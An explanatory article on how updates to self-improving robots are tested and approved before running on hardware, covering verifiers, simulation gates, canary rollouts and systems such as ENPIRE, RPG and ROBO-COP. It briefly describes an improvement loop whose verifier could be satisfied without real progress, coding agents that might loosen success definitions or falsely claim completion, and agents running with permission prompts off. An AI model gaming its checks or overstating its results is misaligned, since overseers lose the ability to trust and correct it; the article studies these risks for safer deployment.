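# How changes to self-improving robots are approved before they reach real hardware

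## What is a deployment approval gate, and what does it approve?

A deployment approval gate is a check that a changed robot system must pass before it may replace the version in use or move a physical machine. These gates matter more now that some robots keep learning after installation and software agents rewrite the training or control programs of other robots. Every round of learning produces a new version, and a person or program must then decide whether that version may act where it can drop, break or hit things.

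A policy is the learned program that turns a robot's observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training adjusts a policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In trial-and-error training, a reward scores each attempt. For example, a robot learning to lift cups might earn a point for lifting the cup off the table and lose one for knocking over the glass beside it. The harness is everything around the learned models that shapes the robot's behaviour, including prompts, memory, skill programs and controller code. A trial is one attempt at a task, either on a real robot or in simulation, where a physics program calculates the effects of the robot's movements. The candidate is the new version being tested, and the incumbent is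 the version now in use.

### What can change

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, describe generation *k* of such a system as a bundle of four parts:

S_k = (Θ_k, H_k, Φ_k, D_k)

Θ stands for the weights of the learned models and H for the harness. Together they form the task-execution system, which does the robot's work. Φ is the improvement procedure, which proposes changes, trains on experience and selects what to keep. D is the store of past trials and feedback. In each round the robot works, its trials go into D, and Φ produces the next Θ and H and, in some designs, the next Φ.

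An "update" can therefore mean different things. Retraining changes the weights. A software agent may instead rewrite control code, as in Act-Observe-Rewrite, a system in the survey that generates new perception and controller code between simulated trials. Memory can change too, as in PhysMem, which keeps hypotheses from earlier physical interactions and tests where they apply. Rewards can also be rewritten. In Eureka, a language model writes the reward code, which Zhou and colleagues place inside Φ because the robot never runs it while working. A faulty reward reaches the hardware only through the policy it helped to train. The improvement procedure can also change, such as when a system switches learning method or lowers the standard for keeping a candidate. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) adds the robot's perception and its model of its own body, which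 has to be updated as the robot wears and is repaired.

Some of these changes are much easier to check than others. Nguyen and colleagues observe that engineers can test, inspect and reverse a new prompt or a correction in words more easily than new weights. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* that a retrained skill comes without a changelog. Engineers cannot compare it with its predecessor line by line, as they could with two programs.

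### Acceptance and release

Zhou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of approval that a gate may give, acceptance and release. Acceptance is the decision to keep a change, so that later versions start from it. Release is permission for a system to operate physically under stated conditions and safeguards. It covers restricted trials as well as ordinary service, so even the first test grasp on a real arm requires a release.

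Acceptance and release can each happen without the other. A system might accept fifty successive policies in simulation while nobody permits any of them to run on a robot. A laboratory might release a candidate for twenty supervised grasps, then decide not to accept it because of how it performed. A better score doesn't settle whether a policy should be released. Zhou and colleagues ask for evidence about the policy together with its observation processing, action interface, monitor and backup controller, under the conditions in which they will operate.

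*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) gives an example of acceptance on a real robot. The system retrained its policy partway through 50 learning trials and evaluated the candidate over ten trials. On one task it kept the candidate, and success rose from 35% to 70% on 20 tests that were not used for training or selection. On another task the candidate failed several evaluation trials, and the system returned to the previous policy. Both candidates controlled the arm during evaluation, so they had permission to run on hardware before the system decided whether to keep them.

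In *RoboLineage* (2026), a software agent reads the evaluation results and writes a release ticket with a recommendation, the risks blocking release, and the version to restore if the release fails. An operator must still confirm any deployment or rollback.

### The verifier and the independent evaluator

The verifier is the part of the improvement procedure that judges candidates. It works in every round, and because it belongs to Φ, the system may end up changing it. Besides making ordinary mistakes, a verifier that judged changes to itself could come to satisfy its own standard without the robot getting any better. Zhou and colleagues therefore also require an independent evaluator, which is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that the improving system cannot read, train on or modify. The evaluator scores the updated task-execution system and judges any change to the verifier. If people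 outside the system add tasks to the evaluator, old scores are no longer comparable with new ones, so they have to re-test earlier generations or compare generations on a fixed subset. Neither the verifier nor the evaluator authorises physical operation.

The survey also grades systems from L0 to L5. L0 systems keep no changes of their own or depend on people for the ones they keep. L1 systems improve on a single task, and L2 systems also revise their improvement procedure. L3 systems improve on several tasks, and L4 systems also revise their improvement procedure across those tasks. L5 requires independent evidence that each revised procedure produces better later improvements than the previous one, which no surveyed system has yet shown. A system can keep its grade if a person must approve its physical operation, but it is graded L0 if a person chooses which updates to keep.

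### One update, six gates

Imagine a warehouse where forty robot arms pack bottles. The arms drop too many wet ones, so the system retrains its grasping policy overnight on a month of its own trials. The new policy could go through up to six gates before it runs on all forty arms. Real projects use only some of these gates, and not always in this order.

Code checks come first because they don't require the robot to move. Software loads the candidate and checks its formats, interfaces and timing. This can catch a policy that expects a camera the arm does not have, or one that outputs joint positions where the controller expects velocities. A pass means only that the candidate is fit for testing. *ZEST* (2026), a project on athletic robot control, stores each policy with its full configuration and uses that record to set up the controller automatically, which removes manual set-up errors.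 A candidate also should not inherit the incumbent's track record just because it has the same name. The software in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) marks a policy's measured quality as stale once retraining has changed the policy, until someone measures it again.

In simulation the candidate can attempt thousands of grasps with varied weights, friction and lighting. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, sets five conditions for a grasping policy and fails any candidate that misses one:

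- at least 92% of grasps succeed
- no collisions
- no more than 3% of objects dropped
- an average duration within 1.1 times the baseline's
- a rate of missed grasps within 1.2 times the baseline's

Setting a separate limit for each measure keeps a combined score from hiding a failure. One VLA completed none of the 68 test scenarios but still got 49 out of 100 on Kim's combined score, because it was quick and hit nothing. The same model had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in another simulator. The objects and camera placements differed as well as the physics, so the simulator alone may not explain the gap, but success in one simulated setting did not carry over to the other.

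Next, one arm runs the candidate on real bottles while an engineer stands by the stop button. This test exposes the effects of wet glass, worn gripper pads and sensor noise, which the simulator left out. A few dozen grasps will probably miss a fault that appears once in a thousand grasps, and they don't test the other thirty-nine arms.

In shadow mode, the candidate policy receives live camera images from those arms and proposes grasps, but the incumbent policy still controls the arms. Engineers can look for unfamiliar bottles, slow responses and cases where the two policies disagree sharply. They cannot tell whether a proposed grasp would have held, because no arm carries it out.

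A staged rollout, which software engineers call a canary release, then gives the candidate control of, say, three arms. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) considers a robot fleet with a new policy for opening caps, and notes that the fleet's average can improve even if the policy performs worse on one version of the gripper. If caps start to slip, the rollout stops, the affected robots leave the work schedule, and each one holds its load and moves to a safe stopping state if it can. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns software agents, adds a rule that matters for any machine that learns while it works: the candidate must not change itself during the canary period, because the version being observed would no longer be the one that passed the earlier tests. Research on canary releases for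 robots is at an early stage. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a scheme for robots and other embodied agents, still lists rollouts on physical hardware as future work.

The regulator, where there is one, mostly examines evidence rather than the robot's grasps themselves. It can catch a hazard that the company left out of its analysis, or a use that the original approval didn't cover. Whether any authority would look at the bottle update depends on the machine and the country. For industrial arms, Kim finds that the safety standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 offer limited guidance on validating learned policies.

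### Why robots differ from ordinary software

Most of this sequence comes from software engineering, where testing is easier because a conventional program gives a definite answer to a fixed input, and a test can settle whether that answer is right. A retrained policy succeeds only some of the time, so its success rate has to be estimated. Qin and colleagues note that any decision to admit the policy is subject to the uncertainty in that estimate.

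Better estimates take more trials, and physical trials are slow. Kim ran 30,000 simulated trials in under 14 hours on one workstation. The longest task in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* allowed 90 seconds per trial, so a hundred full-length trials would take two and a half hours, plus the time to reset the objects. The results are also noisy because the robot sees only part of what happened. If it records a failed grasp as a success, the verifier may keep a harmful change.

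An operator can restore a robot's old weights in seconds, but that doesn't reverse physical damage or injuries such as a crushed hand. As *Physical AI* puts it, "A spilled sample remains lost after rollback." Qin and colleagues also point out that the surroundings may have changed since the old weights last worked. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that a small share of the traffic may be enough to test a software agent that only reads and summarises documents. A robot comes closest to read-only operation in shadow mode. Every later stage puts real objects, and sometimes people, within its reach, so it makes sense to hold the harmless gates first.

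### Gates and runtime safeguards

A deployment approval gate controls which software version a robot runs, whereas runtime safeguards, such as emergency stops, speed limits and filters that block dangerous commands, limit what any version can do at a given moment. Nguyen and colleagues separate a fast loop, in which the robot acts over milliseconds to seconds with its software fixed, from a slow loop of hours to months, in which updates take effect. Gates belong to the slow loop and runtime safeguards to the fast loop.

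A warehouse needs both the gate and the filter, and each can mislead engineers about the other. A filter that keeps correcting an unsafe policy can make it look safe at the gate, so Zhou and colleagues want logs that separate the actions a policy proposed from the actions the robot carried out. Qin and colleagues found the opposite problem in simulation. Their filter removed 98% to 100% of safety violations on five single-arm tasks, but across all six tasks tested it replaced the robot's entire command with zero on 75% to 100% of steps, and the robot barely moved. The success rate was zero on every task. That proves little by itself, because the best task reached only 2% without the filter, but the discarded commands clearly show that the filter was mostly stopping the robot.

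### Does robotics lack an equivalent?

Kim writes that a hard pass/fail check before release is standard in software engineering but "has no established equivalent in robotics". The claim is a single sentence in a review of related work, with no citation or survey to support it, and Kim's company makes such a gate.

Some robotics developers do gate releases, so the claim is wrong if it means that nobody does. Driverless-car companies have formal release procedures. *ZEST*, which appeared a month before Kim's paper, tested policies in an evaluation simulator before they reached the robot, though its criterion was only that a policy "performs as expected". Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which people decided how much autonomy each retrained robot policy received. Automated gates with numerical rules followed within months. Yu built one for policy checkpoints and measured, in simulation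 only, how often it promoted a version that was no better. Qin and colleagues, also working in simulation, tested a gate that stopped all twelve versions they had deliberately damaged, but they had made the damage large enough that this was nearly certain. The gate also rejected 22.5% of the candidates they had not damaged, some of which may have deserved rejection. The ten-trial check in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* ran on a physical arm.

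Gates for learned robot policies exist, but three projects that use them share no common rule for what counts as a pass. Kim requires 92% of grasps to succeed. Yu promotes a candidate outright only if its gain is at least 1.5 times the margin of error, and sends smaller gains for a further test. Qin and colleagues set their threshold at a 10% loss of reward.

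## What stands between a rewritten reward or control program and the real robot?

A language model can rewrite a reward function or a control program in minutes, far faster than anyone can test the result on a robot arm. Early systems did all their rewriting in simulation and used the real robot only at the end. By 2026 some coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, were trying their changes on real arms. Others could keep a change only after it passed a series of simulated tests.

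### Rewards rewritten in simulation

Eureka (2024) uses a language model to write reward code and revise it in rounds. In each round, a policy trains in simulation on the current reward, and the language model then uses the training statistics to revise the code. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as running on thousands of simulated trials a minute. According to Zhou and colleagues, Eureka optimised a separate reward for each of 29 tasks and tested each resulting policy on that same task.

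DrEureka (2024) adapted the method for real robots. Its language model also sets how widely the simulator varies conditions such as friction, so that the policy trains under many conditions before it runs on the robot. All revision still happens in simulation and ends before a policy reaches the robot. Xiao and colleagues don't say who picks that policy, but in their account no result from the robot is used to change a reward.

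Revising the reward in simulation before using the robot keeps many mistakes harmless. If a rewritten reward for lifting cups teaches a policy to fling them, only simulated cups break, and the next revision can correct the reward. But a mistake that the simulator cannot reproduce first appears on the robot, after the revisions that might have corrected it have ended.

### Coding agents on real arms

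ENPIRE, released in June 2026, runs the loop on hardware. It has eight identical stations, each with two arms, cameras, a computer and its own coding agent. An agent can change the learning method, its settings or the control code, then run the result on its station's arms. The agents worked on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, inserting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card in its socket, and cutting the tail off a zip tie.

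At the beginning, people supply a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specify how accurate and how fast the scoring program must be. The agents write the programs that reset the scene and score each attempt, and revise them in response to people's assessments. After that the programs are fixed, and the agents that improve the policy can train on the scores but cannot edit the programs. The scorer is therefore a protected verifier, but it falls short of what Zhou and colleagues call an independent evaluator, which the improving system may not train on.

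Each round then has five steps:

1. **Reset.** The arms put the objects back. For precise tasks, the reset leaves the robot at the start of the hardest part. In pin insertion, the robot begins each trial with a pin already in its gripper above the hole.
2. **Attempt.** The policy moves the arms within fixed limits on their positions and motion. If it crosses a limit, the trial ends as a failure and the reset program takes over.
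3. **Score.** The scoring program gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. For pins it combines the camera's view of the alignment, the height of the gripper and the force on it. For the zip tie it uses two camera views to check that the strap passes through the head, because one view alone can mislead.
4. **Revise.** The agent studies the logs and videos, edits the code and tries again. Each experiment's recordings go into a separate folder, so the agent can tell which change produced which result.
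5. **Share.** Each agent works on its own branch, a separate copy of the training code. It can copy individual changes from the other agents' branches or merge them into its own.

The agents share or abandon ideas according to average success rates, with no fixed threshold for which ones survive, and are told to continue until the policy succeeds in 50 consecutive trials. That target is demanding, since a policy that succeeds 95% of the time would get through a given run of 50 only about 8% of the time, but an agent that keeps testing gets many chances to reach it. The standard for individual ideas is looser. In one pin-insertion run, the most useful idea raised the team's average best success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Changing the number of examples in each training step raised it by only 0.9 points and also counted as an improvement, although a gain that small is hard to tell from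 luck on real hardware.

Xiao and colleagues report a 99% success rate on tasks including block pushing, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting, where a trial counts as a success if the robot completes the task within eight attempts. The attempts are not independent, because the policy gets feedback on what went wrong before it tries again, but if they were, a robot that succeeded in only 44% of single attempts would reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues argue that the ability to recover from a failed attempt is part of what a working robot needs. That is reasonable for a pin that misses its hole, but less reassuring for a misplaced cut, which the robot cannot undo.

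Searching with eight robot stations instead of one cut the time to solve the block-pushing task from about five hours to two, and the time to reach near-perfect pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. But language-model use grew faster than the number of robots, and each robot spent a smaller share of its time moving, because the agents spent longer reading one another's work.

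The safety checks mainly protect the equipment. Besides limiting position and motion, they cap the gripper's force, so a misaligned pin makes the robot stall instead of breaking something. Xiao and colleagues don't describe any test that a new policy must pass before its first movement, or any sensing of people near the arms. The agents work with permission prompts switched off, so nobody approves their individual commands. In effect, when people set the limits, they approved every policy the agents might later write.

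### Tests for new code and skills

Other coding agents practise in simulation and store what they learn in a library of skills, which are short programs or written advice for later tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that such a library can remain after the agent that built it is gone. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a weaker agent that had failed to build a library itself but whose success rate rose by 8.86 percentage points when it was given a finished one. A faulty entry would pass to the next agent just as easily as a useful one.

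Three systems from the second half of 2026 test changes before keeping them. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents write robot programs and save successful repairs as advice, sometimes with a sketch of the code. *HarnessPAI* (2026) wraps a program around a learned policy. The program finds the objects and plans the steps, and the policy handles delicate contact. RPG, the system in *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), revises a shared skill library and the language model prompt that describes how to use it. None of the three changes a model's weights during practice. All of them set the starting scene with a number called a seed, so the old and new versions can be tested on the same arrangement of objects.

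The tests that take the least effort check whether the code works at all. HarnessPAI runs each new program before evaluating it, so that nobody mistakes a software crash for a clumsy movement. RPG checks that a candidate loads, has valid interfaces and uses only information that the real robot will have. The last check matters because a simulator provides the exact position of every object, and a skill that relied on those positions could do well in simulation but be useless on the real arm.

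A change must also repair the failure that prompted it. In HarnessPAI, the coding agent picks three scenes that failed in the previous round and runs the new program on them. In ASPIRE, a new program replaces the best one so far if it scores higher on a small set of debugging scenes, 15 per task in one benchmark. A repair enters ASPIRE's library only if a fresh agent, given the proposed skill, also succeeds at the original task. This guards against advice that helped only the agent that wrote it.

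These tests depend on what counts as success, and a coding agent that chose the definition could make it too easy to meet. Before the first round, HarnessPAI therefore writes a contract that sets the goal and the scenes to test. The contract also lists signals that don't count as success by themselves: a program that ends without an error, a program that reaches its last step, a high intermediate reward, and the coding agent's claim that it has finished. One language model writes the code, and a different one watches the videos and diagnoses the failures.

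A repair can still break something that used to work, especially when many tasks share the same skill. HarnessPAI has the strictest rule against this. After the three repaired scenes pass, it re-runs the whole training set and keeps the candidate repair only if every trial succeeds. Until then the candidate stays in a separate copy, so a failed repair leaves the library unchanged.

RPG allows some losses. It has 22 practice tasks and runs each version five times on every task, for a total of 110 trials. If *J* is the average success rate over all the tasks and *q_i* is the success rate on task *i*, a candidate passes when

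ΔJ > 0 and Δq_i ≥ −0.20 for every task *i*

where Δ means the candidate's result minus the incumbent's. In other words, the average must rise and no task may lose more than one success out of five. One repair raised the success of placing bottles in a bin from one trial in five to all five. A candidate with that gain could lose one success on each of three other tasks and still pass. Several candidates can pass in the same round, so RPG merges the ones it selects and applies the same test to the combination, because two good edits may conflict.

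RPG always compares a candidate with the version just before it, so small losses could add up. A task could fall from five successes to none over five rounds, with each step inside the limit. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the final system succeeded in all ten held-out trials on 17 of the 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues also removed parts of RPG to measure what each contributed, but every variant kept the acceptance test, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from that test.

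ASPIRE checks a skill once, when it enters the library. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that, as the library grows, entries can become outdated, redundant or misleading and hurt performance on individual tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe a more cautious system, KnowBody, which keeps rules about what the robot's body can do. When KnowBody revises an estimate of the body, it suspends every rule that depends on that estimate until it has rechecked the rule.

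All three systems measure success in unseen scenes, but none makes it a condition for keeping a change. ASPIRE runs its program once on held-out scenes after the search is over, and with the language model Claude Opus 5.5 it averaged 99% across 80 simulated tasks. RPG saved the version from each of its 15 practice rounds and tested them all on new scenes only after practice had ended. Success rose from 28.6% for the first round's version to 95.0% for the last. Testing at the end makes sense because scenes used to decide which candidates survive are no longer unseen. However, a change that works only in the practice scenes can be kept, and the problem won't be discovered until the final test.

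Code that passes these tests doesn't go straight onto a robot. RPG accepted changes automatically, but people decided when practice should stop and then adapted the system to the real arm, with changes such as correcting its coordinates and grasp position. They froze the system before the physical evaluation, in which it succeeded in all 30 trials, ten on each of three tasks.

ASPIRE's route to hardware was less direct. The researchers selected three skills from simulation and gave them as advice to a coding agent that controlled a different, two-armed robot. The agent wrote and debugged new programs on that robot. With the advice, the robot lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 trials, up from 13, and opened and pushed a drawer in 11 of 20, up from none. It placed a bowl on a plate in all 20 trials with or without the advice. The advice had gone through the library's entry check, but the new code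 that moved the robot had not.

### Checking each movement before it happens

*RoboDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks individual movements instead of new versions. In the system's usual mode, a learned policy proposes the next 32 actions for two arms. Before the arms carry out any of them, software checks that the proposal has the right format and that the gripper commands are within range, then calculates where the arms would go. A language model that can interpret images, called the Doctor, compares this preview with the current camera views. It can release up to 16 of the proposed actions unchanged or replace them with a correction of one to five steps. The system then discards the rest of the proposal, observes the scene again and gets a new proposal from the policy.

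In one pouring task, the robot held a bottle, but the bottle's mouth was to one side of the cup. The Doctor made a one-step sideways correction without disturbing the grip, and the policy then poured. This kind of correction is closer to a runtime safeguard than to a deployment gate.

The short limits don't always apply. If the robot's average score over three warm-up trials is below 0.30 out of 1, the Doctor takes over all movements and may use up to 150 steps at a time along a route it judges to be clear. The longest movements between observations can therefore occur on tasks where the robot started badly.

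RoboDoctor also stores lessons from earlier trials, and it checks these much less thoroughly than the robot's movements. When the Doctor writes a lesson in the usual mode, software checks that the required fields are present but not whether the lesson is true. No test compares the robot's performance with and without the lesson before the system stores it. Yu and colleagues evaluated RoboDoctor only in simulation, where the success rate rose from 40.8% during warm-up to 49.4% afterwards. Average scores improved on 24 of the 54 tasks, fell on 20 and stayed the same on 10. These figures come from an archive that kept the highest-scoring results from several runs, so they cannot show whether the lessons helped.

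### Failures that each check misses

Code checks miss programs that run without errors but report the wrong result. One lifting skill in RPG told the arm to rise 6 cm. The arm rose by 4.6 to 5.1 cm, but the skill reported 6 cm because it returned the commanded distance instead of measuring the movement. In a comparison of two versions of the library, 12 of 13 uses of this skill failed before a revision made it measure the actual movement, and all 11 uses succeeded afterward.

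Re-running only the failed cases does not show whether a change has made performance worse elsewhere. In the same comparison, the revised library raised success on four tasks from 26 of 40 trials to 37 of 40. On a separate cube-sorting task, the old library succeeded in all six trials and the new one in five of six. Six trials are too few to tell whether the revision caused the extra failure or it happened by chance.

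Retesting old successes has the same weakness when each task gets only a few trials. A new fault that ruins one trial in twenty has a 77% chance of not appearing in five trials. In two of its 15 rounds, RPG kept a revision that passed the practice test but succeeded in one fewer of the 220 held-out trials than the previous version. Comparing a revision with the previous version also doesn't show whether either is good enough. RPG's acceptance rule had no minimum standard for a task, and its final version folded the simulated towel in only three of ten held-out trials.

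Held-out scenes can reveal that a program has memorised the practice scenes, but they usually vary in the same limited ways. By default, RPG's simulator shifts rigid objects by up to 3 cm in each direction and changes the table height by up to 8 mm, but it does not move drawers. Success in these scenes is therefore little evidence that the program would work with a drawer in a different place.

Any simulated test misses what the simulator leaves out. In ENPIRE, Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents. All three solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on the real table, where friction and the robot's own movements varied from trial to trial. A simulator can also be too pessimistic. In RPG, the real arm folded a towel in all ten trials, although Wang and colleagues judged the real folds by a different standard from the simulated ones.

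Physical trials expose those differences, but the scoring program measures only what its designers chose. ENPIRE's pin scorer checks alignment, depth and force, so a pin that went in fully but scratched the box could still count as a success. Motion limits would not detect the scratch either if the arm stayed within them.

A motion preview shows the arm's planned path, but not whether the arm will follow it, whether the grip will hold or how the objects will move. Yu and colleagues add that limiting the number of steps does not prevent collisions, so even a five-step correction could knock a glass off the table.

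## How does a robot decide whether to keep a retrained policy?

Engineers cannot tell from a retrained policy's weights whether it works better than the old one, so they have to run it. In many systems that learn on real robots, the new policy simply replaces the old one, and any decline shows up in the robot's work. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, an October 2026 paper from researchers at Stanford University and NVIDIA, describes a system called ROBO-COP that instead treats each new policy as a candidate. ROBO-COP tries the candidate during the robot's ordinary tasks and keeps the old policy as a fallback.

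### Collecting examples and deciding to train

In ROBO-COP, a language model called the orchestrator writes a program for each attempt at a task. The program can call scripted movements, such as moving the gripper to a set position, or a VLA policy that carries out an instruction such as "pick up the coffee cup". After each attempt, the system adds notes on what worked and what failed to a memory of at most 8,000 characters. The notes can help the orchestrator avoid things the policy does badly, but making the policy better at them requires retraining.

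The training examples come from the robot's own work. Software records the scripted and learned movements as one stream, and two automated judges pick out the useful parts. The text judge reads the program and its output, divides the stream into segments by skill, and labels each one with an instruction. The video judge looks at six frames from each segment. ROBO-COP keeps a segment only if the text judge accepts it and the video judge sees success or useful partial progress. If a robot picks up a cup and later drops it, the task has failed, but the pickup can still become an example. In one recorded trial, the text judge accepted a grasp in which the gripper had closed on air above the cup, but the video judge rejected it.

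A language-model controller decides whether these examples justify training. Fixed rules make it wait until at least 30 trials have produced a usable segment, including at least ten since the last training attempt. The rules also limit it to three training attempts per task. The controller then looks at the examples, recent failures and memory, and answers "train" or "wait". If it chooses to train, it names up to four skills that the new policy should improve. If the software cannot read its answer, ROBO-COP waits.

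Each candidate starts from the original pretrained policy, not the current one, and trains on all the examples collected so far. The weights from a bad update therefore don't carry over to the next candidate, but that candidate may lack a skill that an earlier update added.

### Testing the candidate at work

After training, the robot immediately starts using the candidate in its normal tasks, for up to 25 trials, or ten on a physical arm. The system prompts the orchestrator to try the candidate at least once on a relevant skill. If the candidate fails, the orchestrator can call the incumbent or a scripted movement to finish the job, so a cup that the candidate couldn't grasp may still reach the bin.

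The fallback rescues some tasks but muddies the score, because a task can succeed even though the candidate failed. ROBO-COP therefore checks individual skills as well as whole tasks. A candidate must meet three requirements, the first of which concerns task success:

succ(W) ≥ b − 0.1

Here succ(W) is the share of tasks that succeed during the test window W, and *b* is the incumbent's success rate over up to 30 recent trials. If the incumbent succeeded in 70% of those trials, the robot must complete at least 60% of its tasks during the test, or 15 out of 25.

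The second requirement protects skills that earlier updates were adopted to improve:

r_c(s) ≥ r_inc(s) − 0.1 for every checked skill *s*

The two rates are the shares of calls for skill *s* that the candidate and the incumbent each finished. ROBO-COP checks a skill only if the candidate has received at least five calls for it and the incumbent has a record to compare with.

Finally, a language model reviews what the candidate achieved on its target skills. The model is instructed not to count unclear cases as successes or credit the candidate with work done by scripted movements. If the software cannot read the review, the candidate fails.

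The formulas allow small losses and do not require task success to rise, so evidence of improvement has to come from the review, which has no numerical threshold. The check on earlier skills is also weaker than it looks, because a call can count as finished just because the arm stops moving. For example, a candidate that froze beside a cup could get credit for finishing the grasp.

The standard for task success can also fall. Once ROBO-COP adopts a candidate, that candidate's test trials help set *b* for the next one. With three attempts per task and a 10-point allowance each time, the standard could in principle fall by 30 points. RPG, the skill-library system, has the same weakness because it compares each version only with the one before it.

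### Adopt, revert or too few calls

A candidate that meets all three requirements replaces the incumbent, and its target skills are added to those that later candidates must not lose. If it fails any requirement, ROBO-COP reverts to the incumbent. ROBO-COP never adopts a candidate early, but it can revert early once the candidate has acted in five trials, if a reviewer finds that the candidate keeps failing at its main skill and is clearly the cause of those failures.

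ROBO-COP also discards a candidate that acts in fewer than five trials, calling the test "starved" because there is too little evidence to judge the candidate's quality. *RoboLineage*'s release tickets similarly let a team distinguish a candidate held back because the tests covered too little from one that got worse at a step its predecessor could do.

After adopting a candidate or reverting to the incumbent, ROBO-COP must also correct its memory. Suppose the memory contains advice to use a scripted grasp for a red block because the old policy kept dropping it. If the orchestrator kept following that advice after an update, it would never test the new policy on that block, even if the policy could now pick it up. After a revert, the orchestrator would wrongly apply notes about the candidate's failures to the incumbent. ROBO-COP therefore rewrites references to the candidate and marks any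 advice against using the policy as unverified. It keeps that advice because the update may not have fixed the problem, and later trials can retest the advice. After a starved test, ROBO-COP leaves the memory unchanged, so notes from up to four trials with the discarded candidate could remain.

### Simulation results

The researchers compared ROBO-COP with two other versions of the system. One kept its policy frozen and improved only through its notes. The other retrained every 30 trials and used each new policy without testing it. All three ran 100 trials on each of ten simulated tasks, then 50 held-out tests per task.

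ROBO-COP succeeded in 73.8% of the held-out tests, compared with 64.8% for the frozen policy and 65.8% for the version that used every new policy. Its controller chose to train on seven of the ten tasks and produced 12 candidates, of which the adoption test rejected five. The benefit depended heavily on the kind of task:

| What is enough to complete the task | Frozen policy | Every new policy used | ROBO-COP |
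|---|---|---|---|
| The original policy alone (3 tasks) | 89.3% | 89.3% | 80.0% |
| Scripted movements alone (4 tasks) | 55.0% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Neither alone (3 tasks) | 53.3% | 63.3% | 70.0% |

On the three tasks where the original policy was already enough, ROBO-COP did worse than the system that kept that policy frozen. It adopted updates on two of them. When taking bananas out of a bin, it succeeded in 72% of held-out tests, compared with 90% for the frozen policy. When picking out the biggest fruit, it succeeded in 76%, compared with 90%. Overall, ROBO-COP adopted updates on six tasks and ended below the frozen policy on three of them, so passing the adoption test did not guarantee a better system.

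Some of these differences may have little to do with the updates. Each system learned each task only once, and results varied widely even when the policy stayed the same. On a can-stacking task, ROBO-COP rejected both of its candidates and kept the original policy, yet it scored 62% against the frozen system's 32%. The two systems had identical weights by then and differed only in their notes and past trials.

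The frozen system also did unusually badly on a block-sorting task. It succeeded in 61% of its working trials but only 6% of the held-out tests, where ROBO-COP scored 60%. The frozen system used the notes it had at the end of a poor final stretch of trials for those tests. Without this task, ROBO-COP's average lead over the frozen system shrinks from 9.0 points to 4.0.

It is also hard to say how much the adoption test contributed. The version that used every new policy skipped the test, but it also trained on a fixed schedule, and the researchers did not run a version that kept the controller and dropped only the test. They point out that on three of the four tasks where ROBO-COP rejected its first candidate, using every new policy gave worse results than the frozen policy. This suggests untested updates were risky on those tasks, but they were not the same updates that ROBO-COP had rejected.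 The researchers reported no held-out results for the five rejected candidates, some of which may have been improvements.

### Results on a physical arm

Across three physical tasks, ROBO-COP raised average held-out success from 38.3% to 50.0%. The whole gain came from the adopted update mentioned earlier, which doubled success at moving a pot's lid to a towel and its contents to a plate. On a task with a cup and tape, ROBO-COP rejected its candidate and matched the frozen policy at 40%. On the third task, putting mustard in a bowl and carrots in a pot, the controller never triggered training, and both systems again reached 40%.

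The researchers then forced an update on the mustard-and-carrots task and used it without an adoption test. The updated policy succeeded in four of 20 tests, compared with eight of 20 for the frozen policy. They concluded that the controller had been right to wait. The result supports that conclusion, but with so few tests, luck could account for much of the gap. Because the update skipped the adoption test, the experiment also doesn't show whether ROBO-COP would have rejected the update.

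### Systems that use every new policy

The published algorithm for RECAP, a training method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, does not compare a retrained policy with its predecessor before the new one runs. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeated cycle in which the robot works and people label each trial as a success or failure. In some trials, an expert also takes over to correct mistakes. A separate model learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing, and the system uses those estimates to mark the actions that helped most. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with the marks attached, so that it can later be prompted to produce good ones. Once training finishes, the new policy collects the next batch of trials.

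RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour on espresso making and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. When robots assembled boxes in a factory, the success rate rose after the first round, but the number of boxes completed per hour fell. After the second round, output had doubled. A gate that required faster work would have rejected the policy from the first round.

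*F4R* (2026), which retrains a policy on its observed failures and redeploys it after each cycle, had a similar setback. The policy's success rate at placing a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50% after the first update, then rose to 90% after a second update that used the new failures.

These results are an argument for letting a weaker version run for a while, since its mistakes can show what it needs to practise. But an adoption test can keep the data from those mistakes even if it rejects the policy. ROBO-COP keeps recording trials while it tests a candidate, so a rejected policy can still supply examples for the next one. In both RECAP and ROBO-COP, each round of training starts from the pretrained policy, so the next version can learn from a weak version's data without starting from its weights.

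Some robot fleets change policies much more often. *SOP* (2026) describes a system from the robot maker AgiBot in which a central computer sends new weights to ten robots every 25 training steps. The robots load them between trials, and people can take over when a robot is about to fail. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that updates 16 AgiBot robots every 50 steps, and people can also intervene. Both systems switch to new versions on a schedule. Some of their tasks take several minutes, so there would probably be too little time to run 25 test trials of every version.

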